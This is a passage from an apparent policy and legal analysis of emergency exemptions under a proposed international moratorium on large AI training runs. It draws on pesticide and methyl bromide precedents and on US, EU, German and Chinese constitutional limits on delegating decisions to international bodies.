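PAN Europe, another association and a beekeeper challenged Belgium's emergency pesticide authorisations for sugar beet and other crops, six in all according to Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*. On 19 January 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot use the emergency rule to allow treated seeds that an EU regulation has expressly prohibited. AgroPages carried a report that the ruling would end half of all such exemptions.

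EFSA had looked at whether farmers needed the pesticide, while the judges decided whether the law allowed it at all. EFSA found the French use on sugar beet justified, but France's highest administrative court later revoked the 2021 and 2022 permissions as illegal, according to the Conseil d'État's *Neonicotinoids*. Farmers had already harvested both crops by then.

The ruling also left gaps. Belgium (2023) stopped granting emergency authorisations for seeds treated with any of five substances, even for export. But it concluded that states could still grant emergency authorisations for a substance with no EU approval, unless a regulation had expressly prohibited the treated seeds. Euroseeds (2023), the seed industry's association, noted that the European Commission had not shared the court's interpretation during the case. Several governments were unsure what to do about authorisations already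 in force, and the European Commission (2023) met with them in February.

Four days after the ruling, Britain, which was no longer bound by EU law, allowed a neonicotinoid on English sugar beet for the third year in a row (The Wildlife Trusts, *UK government allows ‘emergency’ use of banned bee-harming pesticide*, 2023).

A need that returns every spring is not really an emergency, and states could have met it through an ordinary procedure. The court's approach would be useful in a moratorium if the agreement applied it in advance, by setting a second, higher limit that no one may exceed even in an emergency. Officials then wouldn't have to decide during a crisis how far an exemption could go.

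### A 30-day power to change the limits

Scher and colleagues give the emergency power in their draft to the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the largest unmonitored chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them, which requires both the United States and China to agree.

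The clause covers "changes" without specifying a direction, so the Director-General could raise a limit as well as lower it. It is probably meant mainly for lowering limits quickly, for example if researchers discover how to train a dangerous model with less computation. But during a cyberattack, a Director-General could argue that failing to train a defensive model was the security risk, and raise the main limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for everyone.

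American and Chinese inspectors could still block individual runs, but if both governments wanted a project, no other state would have a vote.

Even with the 30-day expiry, a developer could also finish the largest permitted run before the old limit returned. At the rate used in the earlier examples, 10,000 H100 chips can perform the required 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The clause doesn't specify what should happen to the model afterwards. If the Director-General lowers a limit by mistake, developers lose a month, but raising one by mistake can produce a dangerous model that still exists after the old limit returns. It would be safer to let the Director-General lower limits in an emergency but not raise them, and to handle urgent training through exemptions for named projects.

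In an emergency, the draft lets states move chips without prior approval, provided they report it as soon as practicable. This is easier to defend for chips than for training, because inspectors can find the chips and have them moved back. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can stop people from using a model once its developer has openly released its weights, the learned values of its parameters.

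The pesticide cases make after-the-fact review look more useful than it would be for AI. The ban on Romania's repeat authorisations came six years late, but it could still prevent use in later seasons. By the time a reviewer objects to a completed training run, the model already exists.

### The medical model in an epidemic

Suppose an epidemic is spreading, and the Japanese developer wants to train its 3 × 10^24 FLOP model to help design treatments. It has 10,000 H100 chips and applies on 1 January 2028. It can start training immediately because the first 10^24 FLOP are within the limit. That part of the training takes almost three days, which gives officials time to check whether an outside body such as the World Health Organization has declared an emergency and whether the developer has shown that existing models aren't adequate.

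Provisional approval could then work like this:

| Date | FLOP used | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 10^24 | Japan's regulator and other states give provisional approval |
| 6 January | 2 × 10^24 | Experts have tested the copy saved on 3 January and found no reason to stop |
| 9 January | 3 × 10^24 | Training ends, and the model stays locked in the data centre |
| 1 March | No further training | Permission to use the model lapses unless the states confirm it |

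A ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for emergency training would be just enough for this project. The ceiling has to cover all training of a model, not each permit separately, or a second country could continue the training under its own allowance.

**Staged release.** Inspectors would switch off the chips at the end of each stage unless the developer had met the next condition. Chips that stopped by themselves would be more reliable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. A reassuring test result at 10^24 FLOP can't rule out a dangerous ability appearing at 3 × 10^24, but a worrying result would stop the training by the two-thirds mark.

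Japan and another state could each hold part of the key that decrypts the weights, so that neither could release the model alone. Hospitals would send questions to the data centre and get answers back. If the states refused to confirm the exemption at the final review, inspectors would erase the weights. That would end use of the model unless an employee or a spy had already made a copy.

**Short expiry.** Europe's 120 days would be far too long, since even with 1,000 chips the developer could finish training with a month to spare. Permission to train could expire after two weeks. Permission to use the model could last until 1 March, when the ordinary 60-day procedure suggested earlier would end. The developer could then start sooner but would still be subject to the ordinary decision.

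A ban on repeat emergency permits would leave a loophole if it were too narrow. The ban on Romania's authorisations, for example, did not cover other crops or pests. If a moratorium banned repeats only for the same virus, a developer could apply again the next year, citing a different one. A broader rule could allow each developer one emergency permit every two years and send any further request to the states for a vote. However, a genuine second emergency would then have to wait for that vote, and people could die because of the delay.

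If Japan could choose which foreign state had to approve its urgent training run, it would probably choose a friend, perhaps one that wanted the same favour later. If the choice always fell on the United States or China, either could block the project for unrelated reasons. States could instead take turns on duty in groups of three, and a project would need approval from two of them within 48 hours. If each state had a 70 per cent chance of approving a sound application and a 30 per cent chance of approving a dangerous one, requiring two approvals out of three would raise the first chance to 78 per cent and lower the second to 22 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if the three were allies. Silence should count as refusal, whereas under the sanctions committees' rule for basic expenses it counts as consent.

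Training a model to respond to a cyberattack would be much harder to fit into this timetable. A company with 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and might then wait nearly two days for foreign consent. States should probably accept that delay and rely on existing models in the meantime, because a model trained to find security flaws for defenders could find them for attackers too.

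## Can a state lawfully hand the decision to an international body?

The emergency procedure depends on a refusal from abroad being able to stop a training run in Japan. Even if Japan has promised other governments to honour such a refusal, that promise may not give a Japanese judge the power to order a company to switch off its chips. International law governs whether a state can bind itself to obey an international body, but the state's own constitution determines whether that body's decisions have legal force at home.

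International law raises few obstacles to handing over the decision. In the 1923 *Wimbledon* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state that accepts treaty limits is exercising its sovereignty, not giving it up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. A government could therefore be obliged to obey an international body's refusal of an exemption even if its own courts would ignore it, and the United States has already been in a similar position.

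### A methyl bromide case in Washington

The closest American precedent came from the methyl bromide exemptions for 2005. The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be new production. They also said that each government "should ensure" that users got new gas only if stocks were inadequate and the users had taken every feasible step to use less.

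The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although evidence suggested that stocks were at least as large as the country's whole allocation. It also let non-critical users draw on those stocks. It considered the agreed tonnages binding but the parties' other conditions "hortatory", meaning recommended but not required.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", so no federal court could enforce them even if the EPA had ignored them. NRDC, an environmental group, had argued that the decisions must limit the EPA because the Act allows these exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the protocol leaves the details to the parties' later decisions.

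The judges relied partly on the wording of the Act, which defines the protocol as the treaty text plus formal amendments and "adjustments". Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were none of these. The treaty text says only that the parties will "decide to permit" certain uses, which the judges called an agreement to agree. The other parties had also approved exemptions for 2006 without starting proceedings against the United States, which suggested that they expected to settle such disputes by negotiation.

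The judges were also worried about delegation. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits this by choosing a reading under which the decisions weren't law. They imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, after which diplomats agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and nobody would think that the agreement had changed American speed limits.

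In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a lawyer who had served on the US delegation in 2003 and 2004 objected to the judges' description of the decisions as political commitments. The lawyer had never heard anyone suggest that the decisions would entirely lack legal force, and thought they could bind the United States internationally even if its courts couldn't enforce them. That seems right, and the judges could have reached the same result by finding only that US courts couldn't enforce the decisions.

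The ruling also leaves open whether an agency can allow more than the parties permitted, because the EPA had stayed within the agreed tonnages. If it had allowed 10,000 tonnes when the parties had permitted 7,659, a challenger would have had a better argument, since the protocol itself bans whatever the parties don't permit. An AI moratorium would most need to prevent the equivalent, an American permit for a training run that the international body had refused.

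Opponents of an AI exemption might not get a hearing in American courts, which hear only people who can show that they face a real injury. The D.C. Circuit at first dismissed NRDC's case because the risk to its members seemed too small, but changed its mind on rehearing. The EPA put the rule's added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000 and an industry expert put it at 1 in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among NRDC's nearly half a million members. Both sides used the same quantitative model of how the ozone layer affects health, but nobody has a comparable model for the harm from a training run.

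### An international judgment that Texas ignored

Two years later, the Supreme Court considered an order from the International Court of Justice. That court had ruled in 2004 that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and it had ordered a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. José Ernesto Medellín, one of the prisoners, was on death row in Texas and asked for his review.

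In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States internationally. But the judgment had no force in American courts, because Congress had passed no law to implement it and the relevant treaties weren't written to operate as domestic law by themselves. The President couldn't make it enforceable alone, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

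Other countries have the same difficulty. The justices noted that 47 countries had accepted the same arrangement for settling disputes, but nobody in the case could name one whose courts treated the international court's judgments as binding domestic law. An AI moratorium that relied on governments' promises to respect refusals of exemptions would have the same weakness in many countries. Its members would have to pass laws making those refusals legally binding.

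### How much power can Congress give away?

Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power, but courts apply this rule leniently. A law must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning it must state the general policy and the limits of the power it grants. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review noted in its comment on the latest case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

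The Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount that phone companies pay into the fund, using projections from the private company that runs it. Six justices upheld both the law and the company's role. The company's role was lawful because it only made recommendations, which couldn't take effect without the FCC's approval, however often the FCC accepted them.

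By the same logic, a federal AI agency could accept nearly every recommendation from an international expert body, provided it was free to reject them. It should not let recommendations become law because it failed to act. The FCC's figure does count as approved if the FCC makes no change for 14 days after publishing it, but the justices accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the figure itself.

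The adviser in that case was an American company that the FCC controlled, so the ruling only indirectly supports using a foreign adviser. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that the limits on delegation are looser in foreign policy and national security because the President has constitutional powers of his own in those fields. That reasoning supports delegating to the President more strongly than delegating to an international body.

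### Who counts as an American officer?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause is probably a bigger obstacle than the delegation test. It requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress allow the President alone, the courts or heads of departments to appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law as an officer. A foreign official who issued binding permits to American companies might count as an officer, but would not have been appointed in any of these ways. A defender could reply that the official's authority comes from the treaty and not from federal law, a question the Supreme Court has never settled.

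The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that reply harder to defend. Six justices held that the President must be able to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because they exercise executive power. A President could not dismiss the staff of an international body, so any executive power they held over American companies would be open to the same objection.

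The ruling also affects national approval. Experience under the wildlife and whaling treaties suggests giving independent reviewers the power to stop a permit, but Congress can no longer protect an American official with that power from dismissal. A President who wanted a favoured company's training run to go ahead could replace the regulator who refused it. The justices left open whether Congress can protect members of bodies that exercise no executive power, so an expert panel that only gave advice might keep its independence, though one whose findings bound the agency probably wouldn't.

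A President also could not safely set up the system with old emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court rejected tariffs imposed under a 1977 law that lets the President regulate imports in an emergency. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the Court thought Congress would have granted such a power "clearly and with careful constraints". Only three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for policies of great economic or political importance. E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* reported that Kavanaugh argued in dissent that this doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. A ban on large training runs would affect some of the country's most valuable companies, so a new statute would be a much safer basis for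 it.

### Foreign inspectors and search warrants

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into private factories, which can conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies in the United States from unreasonable searches. The treaty's negotiators addressed this conflict by requiring each state to give inspectors the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property and searches.

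Congress set the rules for these inspections in a 1998 law. If a factory's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires a neutral inspection plan but no suspicion of a crime. If another country has demanded the inspection because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. American officials accompany the inspectors in either case. The same law lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention doesn't give.

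An AI moratorium could copy the warrants, but other members should insist that Congress leave out the President's power to refuse. Exemptions would seldom require warrants, because the developer could agree to inspections as a condition of the permit. Warrants would matter mainly when inspectors suspected a secret training run.

### Critics and defenders of international delegation

The legal scholar Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that American courts should presume that international bodies' decisions have no direct effect in the United States. His main concern was accountability, since voters can remove members of Congress but not foreign officials. Edward Swaine, whose 2004 article the D.C. Circuit cited, tried to work out how far the Constitution limits such delegation. He took the objections seriously but thought that delegating power abroad could also serve the Constitution's aim of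 preventing the concentration of power.

Oona Hathaway replied in 2008 that the critics exaggerate the loss of sovereignty, because states choose to delegate, usually keep several chances to withhold their consent, and gain benefits they can't get alone.

These scholars disagree about whether consent to a treaty also covers decisions that outsiders make years later. Their disagreement is fairly small for exemptions. When an international body refuses a company an exemption, the company is still under a ban that Congress enacted, so the body has imposed no new duty on it. Bradley's concern applies much more strongly to the power in Scher and colleagues' draft to change the FLOP limit for everyone, which would resemble the 45-mile speed limit.

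### Europe allows more, within narrow limits

The European Union's main rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep scrap prices down. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice ruled that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use judges can check against objective criteria, and not broad discretion over policy.

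The court relaxed this rule in January 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the EU's securities agency to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when it threatens financial stability. The agency had to use judgement, but the court upheld the power because the law limited it. The agency can act only if national regulators have failed to deal with the threat, it must consult other bodies, and each ban lapses after three months unless the agency renews it. A power to grant AI exemptions under detailed criteria could probably pass the same test, but a power to approve anything "safe" might not.

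*Meroni* is about bodies inside the European system, but the Court of Justice has applied similar thinking to an international one. In 1977 it considered a planned fund for Rhine barges, to be run jointly with Switzerland. It had no objection to the fund's powers as such, because the agreement defined them so precisely, but it did object to the planned tribunal.

Companies must also be able to challenge the result. The UN sanctions committee on terrorism listed a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to Kadi, even though the Security Council had required the freeze. If an international AI body refused a European developer an exemption, the developer would therefore need to be told the reasons and be able to have a court review them, even if some of the evidence was secret.

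Germany's constitution is unusually open to international delegation. Article 24 lets the federal parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by passing a law. One result is that the European Patent Office, which is not an EU body, grants patents that take effect in Germany. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints that the office's appeal system gave companies too little protection.

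The same court set out the limits in July 2019, when it ruled on the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks. The claimants argued that the EU had taken a power that Germany never gave it. The judges upheld the system on a strict reading, under which national authorities keep responsibility for most smaller banks. They were uneasy that neither the central bank nor the national supervisors answer directly to elected politicians, but accepted this because the supervisors' powers were limited, courts could review their decisions, and they had to report to parliaments, including Germany's. An AI body could meet these conditions fairly easily if it only approved named training runs under published criteria, but it would have more trouble if it could also rewrite the criteria.

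### China's limits are political

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, the power to ratify important treaties, but doesn't specify what force treaties have in domestic law. The government usually passes or amends laws to carry them out, as it did after joining the World Trade Organization in 2001.

China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the country's treaties to be consistent with its constitution. It also forbids applying them in ways that harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. An official could use that clause to reject almost any decision on AI.

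However, no Chinese court can strike down a law as unconstitutional, and the Standing Committee itself interprets the constitution. If the Communist Party's leaders wanted an international body to decide on Chinese training runs, no judge would stop them, or hold them to the arrangement if they later changed their minds. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing declared the ruling null and void.

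American constitutional objections are therefore more predictable than Chinese political ones, and drafters can do more to address them. Japan, where the medical developer is based, should present fewer difficulties than either country. Its constitution requires that treaties be faithfully observed, and in the usual Japanese view they rank above ordinary statutes.

### Ways to write the law

The table compares letting an international body issue permits itself with four weaker forms of delegation. The legal assessments are estimates, because no court has ruled on an arrangement quite like this.

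| Design | United States | European Union | Germany | China | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International body issues the permit | Doubtful | Possible with precise limits | Allowed by statute | Allowed if leaders agree | None |
| National agency issues it after international advice | Safe if the agency can refuse | Safe | Safe | Safe | Two weeks, or months if it must make a rule |
| Statute requires international consent | Probably lawful | Probably lawful with court review | Allowed by statute | Allowed if leaders agree | No limit unless the law sets one |
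| International body can only refuse | Probably lawful | Probably lawful with court review | Allowed by statute | Allowed if leaders agree | The objection period |
| Legislature fixes the criteria | Helps any other design | Probably essential | Probably essential | Optional | None per case, but updates are slow |

**A national agency issues each permit.** This design is the most likely to survive a challenge in an American court, but it protects least against domestic favouritism. An agency that can reject international experts' advice can approve a training run they opposed, and after *NRDC v. EPA* a court might not intervene.

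Putting an international decision into effect through domestic law can also be slow. The parties agreed on the American methyl bromide exemptions on 26 March 2004, but the EPA didn't issue its final rule until 23 December, about nine months later. Suppose an American hospital group wanted to train the 3 × 10^24 FLOP medical model, and the international steps took 60 days. With a 14-day deadline for the federal permit, approval would take 74 days, less than the 87 days needed to train the model on 1,000 chips. If the agency had to make a formal rule at the EPA's pace, approval would take about 11 months. Congress should therefore let the agency issue permits as individual orders.

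Congress could ban training above 10^24 FLOP and forbid the agency to issue permits without the international body's consent. The Clean Air Act came close to this but didn't mention decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol. If a law did mention such decisions, a court would have to answer the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

A US court would have decent precedents for upholding such a delegation. The Lacey Act makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and federal appeals courts have rejected the argument that this lets foreign governments write American law. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which tobacco inspections could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. Congress had made the rule, and the vote was a condition for applying it. But a sceptical judge could object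 that the tobacco growers were American citizens, unlike a rival government's officials.

Under **a power only to refuse**, the national agency would decide first, and the international body would have perhaps 30 days to object. This is slightly easier to defend legally than requiring the body's consent, because an American officer has approved the run and the foreign officials can never authorise anything. It is also faster when the body is deadlocked, since the permit takes effect unless the body objects. That default suits the medical model, but the statute should require express consent for the safety experiment at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

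**Criteria fixed by the legislature.** Detailed criteria would supply the intelligible principle that American courts look for and the precise limits that European courts want. They can't cure an Appointments Clause problem, because a foreign official would still be applying American law to Americans. A FLOP limit could also be badly out of date within a couple of years if Congress froze it the way it froze the methyl bromide phase-out, which it tied to the schedule in effect on 21 October 1998. Elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, Congress accepted the parties' future adjustments in advance.

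Drafters can also include a fallback in case a court strikes down the main rule. Since 1989, panels of American and Canadian trade specialists have reviewed certain American import duties in place of federal judges, and American agencies must follow their decisions. Congress suspected this might be unconstitutional, so it allowed the President to accept the panels' decisions if a court struck down the rule that made them binding. The D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge in 1997 because the group that brought it lacked standing to sue.

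A moratorium would need a stricter fallback, since a President could decline to accept a refusal. The statute could provide that if a court struck down the requirement for foreign consent, the power to grant exemptions would also lapse. American developers would then face a ban with no exemptions until Congress passed a new law, so they would have good reason not to challenge the requirement.
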